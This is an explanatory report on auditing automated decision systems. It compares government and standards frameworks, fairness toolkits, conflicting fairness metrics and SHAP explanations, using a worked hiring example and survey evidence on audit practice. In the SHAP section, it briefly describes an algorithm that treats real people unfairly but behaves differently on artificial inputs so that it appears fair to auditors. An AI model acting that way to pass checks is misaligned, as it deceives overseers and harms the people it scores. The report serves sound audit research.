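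The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give Knockri a raw impact score of 33 and a mitigation score of 37, based on an older version of the form with different point totals. The mitigation score was high enough for the 15% deduction, which reduced the impact score to 28 and put the project in Level I.

The directive therefore required no peer review, no advance notice to candidates and no staff training, and it allowed decisions without direct human involvement. The main duty specific to this level was to publish a general explanation of how the system worked and how candidates could challenge a decision. The secretariat planned to go beyond these requirements by considering every candidate regardless of the automated score, training hiring managers to interpret the results, and letting candidates choose an in-person assessment instead.

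The form also shows how much such an assessment can depend on the supplier. The secretariat wrote that the software measured behaviour equally well across demographic groups, citing Knockri's own research. It planned to compare the scores of different groups during the pilot, "when technically feasible". At Level I, no outside expert had to examine the supplier's research before the pilot began. An external auditor might well have confirmed the research, but candidates could not learn from the published score whether anyone independent had checked it.

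Publication is still useful because a rejected candidate, a journalist or a rival supplier can read the secretariat's answers and dispute them, which nobody can do with an ALTAI assessment that a company keeps to itself. The secretariat also prepared a separate privacy assessment of the same software, and the 2023 directive reserved the government's right to test proprietary systems and bring in outside auditors. The questionnaire has kept changing. *AI Governance on the Ground*, by the World Privacy Forum, reports that the officials in charge call it a work in progress, and an earlier version had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

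### The UK Information Commissioner's audits

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sends its own auditors into organisations. They check compliance with data protection law, so these are legal audits in Mökander's terms, even though the 2021 survey includes the ICO's framework. Many of the legal questions still concern values, such as whether an organisation uses people's data fairly and openly.

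The version in the survey was a draft from 2020. In *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*, the ICO described a framework made up of procedures for its own auditors and investigators, and guidance that organisations could use to manage their risks. The ICO's *About this guidance* says that the guidance is not a statutory code, so the binding rules are in the law itself. The National Law Review's *UK ICO Launches New Data Protection Audit Framework* (2024) describes nine toolkits that the ICO provides for organisations that want to check themselves. One of them covers AI, and each includes a form for tracking compliance.

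Most ICO audits are voluntary, but the regulator can compel an organisation to undergo one. It chooses whom to approach by risk, using complaints, reported data breaches, news stories and whistleblower tips. The auditors and the organisation agree on the scope, which can include up to 13 areas. These include familiar privacy law topics, such as security, transparency and the lawful basis for using the data, as well as topics closer to AI ethics, such as discrimination and bias, statistical accuracy, human review, and trade-offs between competing aims.

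Before the visit, the auditors read the organisation's policies, technical specifications, design documents, training materials and risk assessments. They then interview staff, watch people work, look at examples of how the system processes personal data and, where appropriate, test the safeguards. At the hiring company, they could check a policy stating that recruiters review every low score by asking a recruiter to share a screen and show how the review works.

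The draft report usually follows within 10 to 15 working days and includes an assurance rating for each area and ranked recommendations. The ICO's template for these reports, *AI Data Protection Audit Report*, has a table that lists each expected safeguard with the shortcoming the auditors found, their recommendation and its priority. The organisation has to accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation and say who will carry it out and when. This links findings to decisions more directly than ALTAI does, because managers have to respond to the report.

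The ICO publishes an executive summary with its overall opinion, the good practice it found and the areas that need improvement, but not the detailed findings. It acknowledges that an inspection of three to five days "cannot be deemed to be conclusive" when a system processes large amounts of personal data. The audits are free and the ICO regards them as mainly educational, but it may take enforcement action even against an organisation that volunteered if its auditors discover a serious breach.

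### ForHumanity's criteria and the ISO standards

ForHumanity, a non-profit, modelled its approach on financial auditing. Its volunteers write criteria that an outside auditor can apply in the same way at every company, and a company either meets each criterion or does not. The criteria cover the organisation as well as its software. For example, an auditor may have to check whether a company has a suitably trained ethics committee and whether that committee recorded its decisions about the system.

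ForHumanity trains and certifies individual auditors, and it bars them from advising a company on compliance and auditing the same company. The ban addresses the conflict of interest that Power had observed in financial auditing. Auditors examine the documents, test results or records that each criterion requires, and the intended result is a certificate. Binary criteria leave auditors less room to be lenient with a paying client, but they work best for things that are easy to verify. For example, an auditor can more easily confirm that the hiring company's ethics committee chose a definition of fairness than that the definition is a good one.

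The standard ISO/IEC 42001 applies less directly to individual AI systems. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to direct its work on AI.

An organisation that adopts the standard must write an AI policy, assess risks and the effects of its AI systems on people and society, and keep records. It must also conduct internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls, which are specific safeguards such as documenting where data came from. The organisation decides which apply and justifies leaving out the others.

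Organisations that want a certificate hire a certification body. Its auditors first examine the organisation's documents, then check whether staff follow them. They return every year for a smaller audit, and the organisation needs a full reassessment after three years. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors.

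An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to a company's management system, not its AI models. The hiring company could get one because it identifies risks, assigns responsibility and follows up on complaints, even if one version of its scoring model treated some applicants unfairly. A well-run company should be more likely to notice and correct the problem, but this is a claim about how organisations behave, and the certificate is weak evidence for it. De Weert (2024) also noted that the standard had yet to be reviewed in practice, in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework*, a bachelor's thesis written during an internship at the accounting firm KPMG.

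### Guidance from the United States and tests from Singapore

The AI Risk Management Framework is often mentioned alongside these frameworks, although it is not an audit procedure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in January 2023 for voluntary use. Nandi (2025), in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance*, traces the framework to a 2020 law and says it is meant to help organisations manage the risks of AI and develop it responsibly.

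NIST groups the work under four headings. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the context and the people affected, "measure" covers testing for risks, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them. The hiring company could use these headings to organise its work, and an auditor could later compare its conduct with them. But NIST does not issue certificates or set a passing score, so a company's statement that it follows the framework is weak evidence of how well its model performs.

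Singapore's AI Verify combines questions about a company's procedures, organised under 11 principles, with technical tests of the model for properties such as fairness and robustness. The government launched it in 2022, two years after the governance framework in the 2021 survey, and made the software freely available in 2023. A company can run it on its own computers without giving anyone else the model. The resulting report is for customers or managers and includes no verdict on whether the system is ethical. Unlike the ISO certificate, the report covers a single system, but the company decides whether to bring in an outside tester.

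The table compares the frameworks on the points that matter most to someone reading the result.

| Framework | Baseline | Subject | Who does the work | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI (EU) | Seven requirements for trustworthy AI | One AI system | The organisation itself | Its own answers | Overview of gaps, no pass or fail |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Weighted questions under a government directive | One automated decision system | The department responsible | Its own answers, with documents on request | Published score, impact level and duties |
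| ICO audit (UK) | Data protection law | An organisation's use of personal data in AI | The regulator | Documents, interviews, observation, some tests | Ratings and recommendations, with a published summary |
| ForHumanity | Binary criteria | A system and the organisation around it | Certified independent auditors | The record or test that each criterion calls for | Certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements of the standard | The management system for AI | Internal auditors and a certification body | Policies, records, interviews | Certificate for the management system |
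| NIST framework (US) | Recommended outcomes under four headings | An organisation and its AI systems | The organisation itself | Its own choice | No certificate or score |
| AI Verify (Singapore) | 11 principles | One AI system | The company or a tester it hires | Answers about procedures, technical tests | Report, no pass or fail |

Federal bodies under the directive must complete the Canadian assessment, and the ICO can compel an organisation to accept an audit. Companies generally adopt the other frameworks by choice or because a customer insists.

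### Different questions about the same model

Suppose the hiring company's model gives lower scores to people who spent years caring for a relative, and nobody at the company has noticed. Whether an assessor discovers this depends partly on the framework they use.

A team completing the Canadian questionnaire would describe the people affected, how long a rejection affects them, whether they can appeal, and any steps taken to reduce bias in the data. These answers determine how much scrutiny the model will get, but the team could complete the form without comparing carers' scores with those of other applicants. If the result was Level I, perhaps nobody else would make the comparison either.

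An ICO auditor would want to know whether the company had a lawful basis for using the applicants' data, whether it had told them about the model, and whether recruiters could meaningfully overrule a score. If the agreed scope included discrimination and bias, the auditor could ask for the company's test results. But if the company had tested only for differences by sex and ethnicity, it might have no results for carers.

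An auditor certifying the company against ISO/IEC 42001 would check whether it had a procedure for assessing effects on applicants and had followed it. If it had, and managers had considered the lower scores and accepted them under the company's own policy, the auditor might not object. Someone using ALTAI would be more likely to question the scores themselves, since the list includes unfair bias and social impact, but that person would probably work for the company.

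*Artificial intelligence in the hiring process*, the Government of Canada's advice to its public servants, is more direct about what a recruiter must know. It permits managers to score or rank candidates with AI only if they can explain the tool's role, its criteria, how it assessed each candidate and how they used the result. One of its examples of inappropriate use is a tool that scores résumés on unknown parameters. A recruiter who could explain why an applicant with a four-year gap scored low would have found the problem without a statistical test.

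Using different frameworks can also lead a company to opposite decisions. To find out whether the model treats disabled applicants or carers unfairly, the company needs to know which applicants belong to these groups, so someone concerned with fairness under ALTAI would want it to collect this information. An ICO auditor would ask whether the company needed such sensitive data and was allowed to hold it. Both concerns are reasonable, and the ICO includes trade-offs among its scope areas for this kind of conflict. A company that used only one of the two frameworks might not notice the conflict.

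Frameworks also differ in when the assessment takes place. Canadian departments should complete the questionnaire when they begin designing a system, while a bad idea is still cheap to abandon, and again before they put the system into use. Certification schemes tend to start later. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks, and the Implementation Chasms* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed an OECD catalogue that contained 24 trust or quality marks for AI in July 2025. These marks most often covered the testing and operation of a system, and much less often its planning or the collection of data. The paper relied on the OECD's own classification, and its finding may not apply to schemes outside the catalogue. At the hiring company, an auditor who arrived at the testing stage could still discover the penalty for carers, but by then the company would have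 paid for a model trained on the careers of its past employees.

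## What do the auditing tools measure, and what do they miss?

An auditor who suspects that a company's hiring model penalises carers has to compare carers' scores with those of other applicants, whichever framework the company has adopted. Several tools calculate or display such differences, and others help explain them.

### Measuring and displaying group differences

Researchers at the University of Chicago released Aequitas in 2018. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) presents it as a way for data scientists and policymakers to test a model for several kinds of bias. The auditor supplies a table with one row per person, giving the model's decision, the correct answer and the person's group. For each group, the program counts the correct and incorrect selections and rejections. The *Aequitas* page on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, gives formulas for the measures,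 which are mostly simple fractions of these counts. The auditor doesn't need the model itself, so *Fairness in KI-Systemen* (2023) describes Aequitas as suitable for outside auditors.

IBM's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* describes a toolkit aimed more at developers. The toolkit has measures for datasets as well as models, and algorithms for reducing bias. The hiring company could use it to check its records of past employees before training a model on them. Microsoft's Fairlearn treats the model as a black box, so users do not need to know how the model works. According to Mökander and colleagues, Fairlearn's interactive charts help users compare the performance of different models.

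Overall figures can hide a problem in a smaller group. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of four groups, and a model selects 50% of younger women and older men but 30% of younger men and older women. Overall, it selects 40% of women, men, younger people and older people. An auditor who checked sex and age separately would find no difference, although the model selects older women much less often than older men. FairVis, a visual tool from 2019, helps users find such subgroups.

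An auditor can also use the What-If Tool to experiment on single cases. Google's *The What-If Tool* (2018) introduced it as a way to probe a model without writing code. The user edits an example, runs it through the model again and sees how the result changes. At the hiring company, an auditor could delete a four-year career gap from an application and see whether the score changes. This resembles Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with names on résumés, except that the auditor needs access to the model.

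Developers have maintained some of these programs better than others. Fairlearn had a new release on 7 June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn* page. piwheels' *aif360* page dates the newest version of AI Fairness 360 to 8 April 2024, and Ecosyste.ms' *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)* page lists 210 unresolved issues. Aequitas 1.0.0 was about two years old in December 2025, according to the software distributor Cloudsmith. It was still the current version in May 2026. The What-If Tool was last released in October 2021, according to RepositoryStats' *what if tool* page. Old programs can still calculate correctly, but they may not run alongside newer software.

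These programs work best with models that give each person a score or a yes-or-no answer. If the hiring company asked a language model to summarise each application, the programs would have no scores or decisions to compare. Newer tools such as Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024, send a language model many prompts and grade its replies. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, uses one AI model to hold long conversations with the model under test and another to grade the transcripts.

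### The hiring model in numbers

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply to the hiring company. Group A has 250 qualified applicants and group B has 150. The model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

In group A it selects 225 people, of whom 200 are qualified and 25 are unqualified. In group B it selects 155 people, of whom 120 are qualified and 35 are unqualified. An auditor could calculate the following figures from these counts.

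| Measure | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% | Impact ratio 0.69 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected (true positive rate) | 80% | 80% | Equal |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected (false positive rate) | 10% | 10% | Equal |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified (precision) | 88.9% | 77.4% | Unequal |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. For this model, it is 31% divided by 45%, or about 0.69. This fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination.

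Equalised odds requires true positive and false positive rates to be the same across groups, and the model meets both conditions. Qualified applicants have the same chance of an interview whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of unqualified applicants.

The model also fails predictive parity, which requires equal precision for both groups. A recruiter who interviews the selected applicants will find that about one in nine from group A is unqualified, but more than one in five from group B. The recruiter might start to distrust the model's recommendations for group B, including the good ones.

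Correcting one failure can make another worse. The model could achieve predictive parity by selecting 15 unqualified people from group B instead of 35, while still selecting 120 qualified ones, which would raise its precision in that group to 88.9%. But the selection rate in group B would fall to 27% and the impact ratio to 0.60. Equalised odds would fail too, because unqualified applicants from group A would be more than twice as likely to be selected as those from group B.

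The company could satisfy both the four-fifths rule and equalised odds by making the model less accurate. If the model selected 30% of the unqualified applicants in both groups, the selection rates would be 55% in group A and 45% in group B, for an impact ratio of 0.82. The recruiters would then interview 180 unqualified people instead of 60, and precision would drop to 72.7% in group A and 53.3% in group B.

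### Why the measures conflict

The conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity became famous through COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS's errors were worse for Black defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) reports that, among defendants with no recorded reoffence, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low-risk. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

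Both sides had described the program correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in a longer version of the paper, showed that the disputed quantities depend on each other:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the property the model predicts. In the hiring example, p is 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B. For group A the formula gives 1 × 0.125 × 0.8, or 10%. For group B it gives about 0.429 × 0.292 × 0.8, which is also 10%. If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. A useful model could avoid this only by never selecting an unqualified applicant.

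In the COMPAS data, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Any program with equal precision for both groups would therefore have had unequal error rates. These errors can still cause harm. Chouldechova also showed that if courts gave harsher penalties to defendants rated high-risk, Black defendants who did not reoffend would on average receive harsher penalties than white defendants who did not.

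Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 70%, 70% have the property in question.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
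- Balance for the negative class: people who lack it get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the base rates are equal.

To see why, let x be the average score of unqualified applicants in the hiring example and y the average score of qualified ones. The two balance conditions make these averages the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of qualified people in each group, so 250x + 250y = 250 for group A and 350x + 150y = 150 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every qualified applicant gets a score of 100% and every unqualified one gets 0%. If the groups had the same base rate, the two equations would be equivalent, and less accurate models could also satisfy them.

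The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so experienced recruiters estimating probabilities would face the same conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates across the groups. The theorem does not show that every pair of fairness measures conflicts, or that a particular unfair result was unavoidable. The hiring company might still be able to build a model that makes fewer mistakes in both groups.

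### What the calculations leave open

Mökander and Floridi conceded that choosing the measure is a political decision. Aequitas can calculate all the figures in the hiring example, but its user decides which ones matter, and Saleiro and colleagues acknowledged that there was no consensus on the right one. Two honest auditors could reach opposite verdicts from the same table if one reported equalised odds and the other reported the impact ratio. A qualified applicant may care most about having an equal chance of selection, while a group that employers have long excluded may care more about how many of its members get interviews.

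The auditor also needs to know where the "correct answer" in the table came from. The hiring company might label applicants as qualified if they resemble past employees whom managers rated highly. Suppose those managers underrated group B, and 100 of the 350 people labeled unqualified could in fact do the job. If the model selected 10% of these 100, it would have selected 130 of the 250 truly qualified applicants in group B, or 52%, compared with 80% in group A. Aequitas would still show 80% for both groups, because it compares the decisions with the labels it was given. Half of each group would really be qualified, so the managers' mistake would have created the difference in base rates that caused the conflict.

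Chouldechova raises the same problem with COMPAS. Researchers can see only the reoffenders who were caught, and in the statistics she cites, US police cleared just 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than another, a fairness test based on police records can mislead.

Documents may provide information that calculations can't. A datasheet records how and why somebody collected a dataset, and a model card records what a model is for and how well it performs, ideally for different groups. If the hiring company's datasheet stated that the labels came from managers' ratings, an auditor would know to ask how the managers rated people. But the auditor would be relying on the company's account. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such disclosed information from evidence that auditors gather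 through their own access to a system, by querying its model or inspecting its database. With that access, the auditor could check whether the datasheet was true.

The group measures cannot show whether a system is worth using. A program that selected 30% of applicants at random would have an impact ratio of about 1 and would pass equalised odds, even though it used no information about them. A model that judged applicants by their facial expressions could produce the same table of results as one that judged samples of their work, so the table cannot settle whether an employer should judge people by their faces, which is a question about the system's purpose.

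### Why SHAP can miss discrimination by proxy

The group measures show that a difference exists but not which parts of an application caused it. To identify those parts, auditors often use SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the features of the application, such as experience or test results.

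The calculation begins with the average score and adds the applicant's features one at a time. Each feature's marginal contribution is the change in the expected score when it is added. Since this can depend on which features came earlier, SHAP averages it over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

In this formula, φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, M is the number of features, and f(S) is the expected score given only the features in the set S. The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The contributions of all features add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

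Suppose the hiring model gives everyone 70 points and subtracts 5 for each year out of work. Women have spent three years out of work on average and men one, and equal numbers of each apply, so the average score is 60. For a simple model like this one, Lundberg and Lee show that if the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. A woman with a three-year gap therefore gets −5 for the gap. Every applicant gets 0 for sex because the model does not use it, even though women average 55 points and men 65.

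The career gap is a proxy here, meaning a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic. An auditor who looked only at the value for sex would conclude that the model treats women and men alike. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) made a similar inference when it equated a negligible SHAP value for a protected characteristic with demographic parity, which requires scores to be independent of group membership. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the model ignores the protected feature but uses another feature that completely determines it. The protected feature has a Shapley value of zero, although the scores are not independent of it.

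The result also depends on how the software calculates the expected score. Lundberg and Lee's definition accounts for relationships between features. Suppose an auditor adds sex to the list of features. Knowing only that an applicant is a woman lowers the expected score from 60 to 55, because women tend to have longer gaps. Learning her sex when the three-year gap is already known changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders of learning these facts gives −2.5 for sex and −2.5 for the gap. But these relationships are hard to estimate, and common shortcuts assume that features are independent.

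In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) compared eight methods and found only two that could attribute importance to a variable the model does not use. One was their own, cohort Shapley, which compares an applicant with real people who have similar features. It needs only the model's predictions, so they could apply it to COMPAS without access to the program. They acknowledge that attributing importance to an unused variable is controversial. A company could reasonably say that its model does not use an applicant's sex, but a woman with a lower score might reasonably reply that the effect on her is the same as if it did.

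SHAP has other weaknesses as an audit tool. It can give a low value even to a protected feature that the model does receive. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) reports that sex ranked among the least relevant features in one model, although a simulation of the links between features indicated significant bias. Rankings can also be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when a proxy is closely correlated with another useful feature, audits of two separately trained models can disagree about the proxy half the time. The paper recommends training many models and combining their explanations.

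A company could also exploit the method. Many versions of SHAP combine features from different people and test the model on these combinations, some of which describe impossible applicants. Mase and colleagues cite an experiment in which an algorithm treated real people unfairly but appeared fair because it behaved differently on such artificial cases. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that SHAP cannot show whether the model an auditor queries is the one the company uses.

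If the auditor knows which applicants are women, comparing the average scores of women and men would expose the ten-point difference at once. SHAP could then help to trace it to career gaps. An auditor can also test the features directly for proxies. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes flagging a feature if any range of its values contains a high enough share of people from a protected group. The threshold is:

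T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is the minimum ratio of the values' frequency in the group to their frequency among everyone else. If carers make up 10% of applicants and the auditor sets B at 10, the threshold is about 53%. The test then flags career gaps as a proxy if carers make up 60% of the people with gaps of at least four years, even if most carers have shorter gaps and the overall correlation is weak.

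Adjusting the threshold to the size of the group matters because a fixed one would protect small groups less. To reach a fixed threshold of 95%, the values would have to be 19 times as common among the group's members as among other applicants if the group made up half of the applicants, but about 614 times as common if it made up 3%.

Sharma leaves the choice of B to the organisation, and notes that lenders and regulators accept credit scores even though they differ between demographic groups. The test also examines only one feature at a time, so career gaps, part-time work and postcode might each pass even if together they reveal who had cared for a relative.

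## Are the frameworks and tools really used in isolation?

An auditor who relies on a single tool, such as SHAP, can miss a problem that another method would expose. In a 2021 paper, Mökander and colleagues described the existing frameworks and tools and wrote that "these tools are often employed in isolation". They cited no evidence for this claim, but it is a premise of their main recommendation, which is that an audit should combine frameworks and tools in one structured process that follows a system throughout its life.

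Mökander and colleagues based their paper on 122 articles and reports, which they found by searching five databases, and on a selection of ten frameworks and eight tools. Such documents describe what a tool calculates, but not what people do with the result. The Aequitas manual, for example, doesn't show whether a company ran the program once out of curiosity or as part of a full audit. The researchers did not count the users of any framework or tool, or ask them what else they used, so their claim that these are "often" used in isolation was an informed impression.

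Some later reviews have the same limit. *Putting AI ethics to work* (Ayling and Chapman, 2022) compares practical tools for AI ethics with established good practice in impact assessment. Such a comparison can show what the tools lack, but finding out how organisations use them requires talking to the users.

Isolated use means applying one framework or tool without connecting its findings to other evidence or to a decision about the system. At the hiring company, it could take several forms:

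- **A tool without a framework.** A data scientist runs Aequitas and finds an impact ratio of 0.69, but nobody has the job of acting on it.
- **A framework without measurement.** The company completes the EU's assessment list without comparing any applicants' scores.
- **One value at a time.** The company tests for discrimination and never considers privacy.
- **One stage of the system's life.** The company audits the model before launch, but not after retraining it on new data.
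- **One team alone.** The data scientists test the model while the lawyers write a privacy assessment, and neither group reads the other's work.

A company could avoid some of these and still do the others, so evidence for one does not establish the rest.

### Procedures and tests

The most detailed evidence comes from interviews with auditors. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) contacted 100 AI ethics auditors and interviewed 34 of them between April and August 2022. They worked at 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and the other five had internal auditors. Each interview took about 45 minutes and covered what the auditors examined, why companies wanted audits, whom the auditors consulted and what went wrong.

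Ten of the 23 organisations did governance (process-oriented) audits, and five did algorithmic (technology-oriented) audits. Four sold software, usually to assess bias, privacy or explainability. Only four, or about 17%, did both kinds of audit.

These figures cover what each organisation offered, not what each audited company received. The hiring company could pay one firm to review its procedures and buy testing software from another. Somebody would still need to connect the two sets of results, for instance by asking whether the managers who approved the model had seen the scores for different groups.

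Some auditors who tested a model also examined how the company had developed and managed it, but more often they looked only at the model's outputs. How thoroughly they could test the model depended partly on whether the company was able and willing to share it and its data.

Schiff and colleagues found their interviewees through LinkedIn, company websites and personal contacts, and nearly all of the interviewees' work was for private companies. The proportions might be different among journalists, public auditors or campaigners.

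A larger survey, by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, also suggests that auditors often use tools without a common procedure. Of the 152 audit practitioners surveyed, 62% used existing tools, such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit, according to *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024). If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 55% used existing tools without a standardised framework.

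Schiff and colleagues found that auditors often wrote their own frameworks, software and report templates. A consultant with a carefully designed private procedure would still count among the 93% who did not use a standardised one.

Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 tools, including checklists and statements of principle, and interviewed 35 practitioners who used such tools at 24 organisations. They placed 184 of the tools in a group for setting and managing standards and 116 in a group for analysing a model's performance. Only 8% of the standards tools included any code or data, whereas most tools in every other group did. An auditor who chose a typical document from the standards group would therefore have to find the tests elsewhere.

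Even fewer tools helped with what comes after a test. Ojewale and colleagues found 13 tools for advocacy (pressing for changes in response to the findings) and two for communicating results to a wider audience. They acknowledge that they searched mainly in English and found mostly Western tools, but a few missed tools could not explain such a large imbalance.

The interviews suggest that auditors try to fill these gaps themselves. Many adapted existing tools or built new ones. One government auditor said that people in that position had to "find open source tools and put them together ourselves", and needed expertise to know what to look for. The difficulty was that nobody had supplied a combination that worked. But the auditor was combining tools, which is evidence against the simplest version of the 2021 claim.

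*Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (Sewandono, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes the same problem at one of the four largest accounting firms. Sewandono interviewed three auditors in the Netherlands, each of whom had worked on about three AI assignments. The auditors first agreed on the relevant laws and risks with the client. They then took questions from several existing frameworks, asked the client for evidence on each question and put the findings in a single report.

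The auditors told Sewandono that they struggled to decide which questions were relevant and to fit questions from different frameworks together. One called the process unstructured. Their accounts show that experienced auditors can use many frameworks at once and still lack a reliable method for combining them, though three people at one firm, where Sewandono was an intern, cannot represent the profession.

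### One value at a time

Benbouzid and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people often view the auditing of machine learning through a single ethical concern, such as discrimination. The auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed had a slightly wider view. They focused on bias, privacy and explainability, and testing for unfair differences between groups was among their most common activities.

Three values are still far fewer than most sets of principles contain. The hiring company's model could pass tests of all three even if recruiters had stopped using their own judgement and accepted its scores. A test of bias would not detect this loss of human autonomy.

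Practitioners noticed these omissions. An auditor from a civil society group told Ojewale and colleagues that guidance on the parts of an audit other than fairness would be welcome. The government auditor who combined tools was looking for a single resource that also covered explainability, privacy and transparency.

Sewandono collected 14 frameworks, divided them into 595 questions and labelled each with one or more of 23 topics. None of the six frameworks from academic publications had a question labelled as concerning autonomy. Three had none on privacy and two had none on fairness. Three of the seven questions in the shortest one concerned explainability.

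One academic framework, capAI from the University of Oxford, was much broader, with 40 questions that covered 19 of the 23 topics. Auditing and regulatory bodies also tended to write extensive frameworks. An auditor who uses only one framework may therefore miss little or a great deal, depending on which one.

In the newest survey, Papademas and colleagues analysed the OECD's catalogue as it stood in July 2025, when it listed 938 tools for trustworthy AI. Transparency was the tools' most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer tools dealt with explainability or digital security, and very few with environmental sustainability. Developers had produced many more tools since the 2021 paper, but these still covered the main values very unevenly.

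The shortage of explainability tools seems to contradict Schiff and colleagues' finding that auditors worked on explainability a great deal. Part of the difference may come from the OECD's labels, which separate explainability from transparency. A count of tools is also a poor guide to how much people use them, because one popular program can serve thousands of auditors while dozens of others may have hardly any users. SHAP, for example, was the most popular tool for analysing performance that Ojewale and colleagues found on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

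Academic research on auditing is often narrow too. For *Ethics-based AI auditing*, Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024) searched four databases for studies published before March 2022, found 3,331 records and kept 343 after reading titles, abstracts and keywords. They describe the literature as fragmented, with separate studies of search engines, facial recognition, social networks, online shops and job boards, many about a particular issue such as bias.

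This is weak evidence about how companies conduct audits. A researcher who measures bias in a search engine may have chosen a narrow question on purpose and may not claim to have audited the whole system. Laine and colleagues also found discussions of eight principles across the literature, including autonomy and beneficence, though a practitioner would have to collect this knowledge from many papers.

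### One stage of a system's life

An audit before launch would miss later changes to a system. The hiring company might retrain its model every month, or its recruiters might start using the scores to reject people automatically.

Many frameworks do little to prevent their use in isolation. Four of the six academic frameworks in Sewandono's comparison had no question about repeating the assessment periodically. Trust marks for AI also tend to focus on finished systems, although what a certification scheme covers doesn't show what auditors do in practice.

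The interviews are more mixed. An internal auditor in Canada described examining a model from the design stage onwards, checking whether the developer had chosen the right approach and data and tested the model properly. Other auditors told Schiff and colleagues that companies increasingly wanted to monitor their models after launch. Some auditors helped set up dashboards that flagged a drop in performance, a growing gap between demographic groups or a change in the data. They found it hard to decide how large a change should trigger a response.

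Auditing a system again was not always possible or simple. One American auditor said clients had stopped using several of the systems her organisation had audited. When the auditors could return to a system, they often found the previous year's measures were out of date. An audit may therefore happen only once because the system was short-lived, and a repeated audit may not be comparable with the first.

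Sewandono compared the 14 frameworks with a commercial platform for monitoring AI and concluded that the platform could cover technical parts of an audit, but not matters that depend on context, such as human oversight or the well-being of society. The hiring company could run such a platform every day and still not know whether its recruiters felt free to overrule the model.

One counter-example is a procedure by Benbouzid and colleagues, who criticised toolkits that help with only one task. It assigns questions from the EU's assessment list to the steps of a system's life, from defining its purpose to operating it. Their trials in two organisations show that auditors can cover a system's whole life with existing material, but two trials are too few to tell how many do. Schiff and colleagues did not count how many systems auditors examined more than once, so the claim that audits usually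 cover a single stage remains plausible but unproven.

### One team alone

Several auditors described companies whose departments did not cooperate. One told Schiff and colleagues that many companies had "three teams working in silos on these issues". Another recalled that a client's data scientists wanted to keep the discussion technical and did not necessarily want to hear from other teams. A participant in the study by Ojewale and colleagues saw a gap in culture or communication between engineers and the legal and compliance staff.

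Toolkits can reinforce this separation. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found a mismatch between the work their creators imagined and the support the toolkits gave. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary, most of the toolkits concentrated on technical work with models, even when they also described fairness as a social problem. They gave people without technical jobs only vague roles, such as raising concerns. A recruiter at the hiring company who suspected the model was unfair to carers would get little help from such a toolkit.

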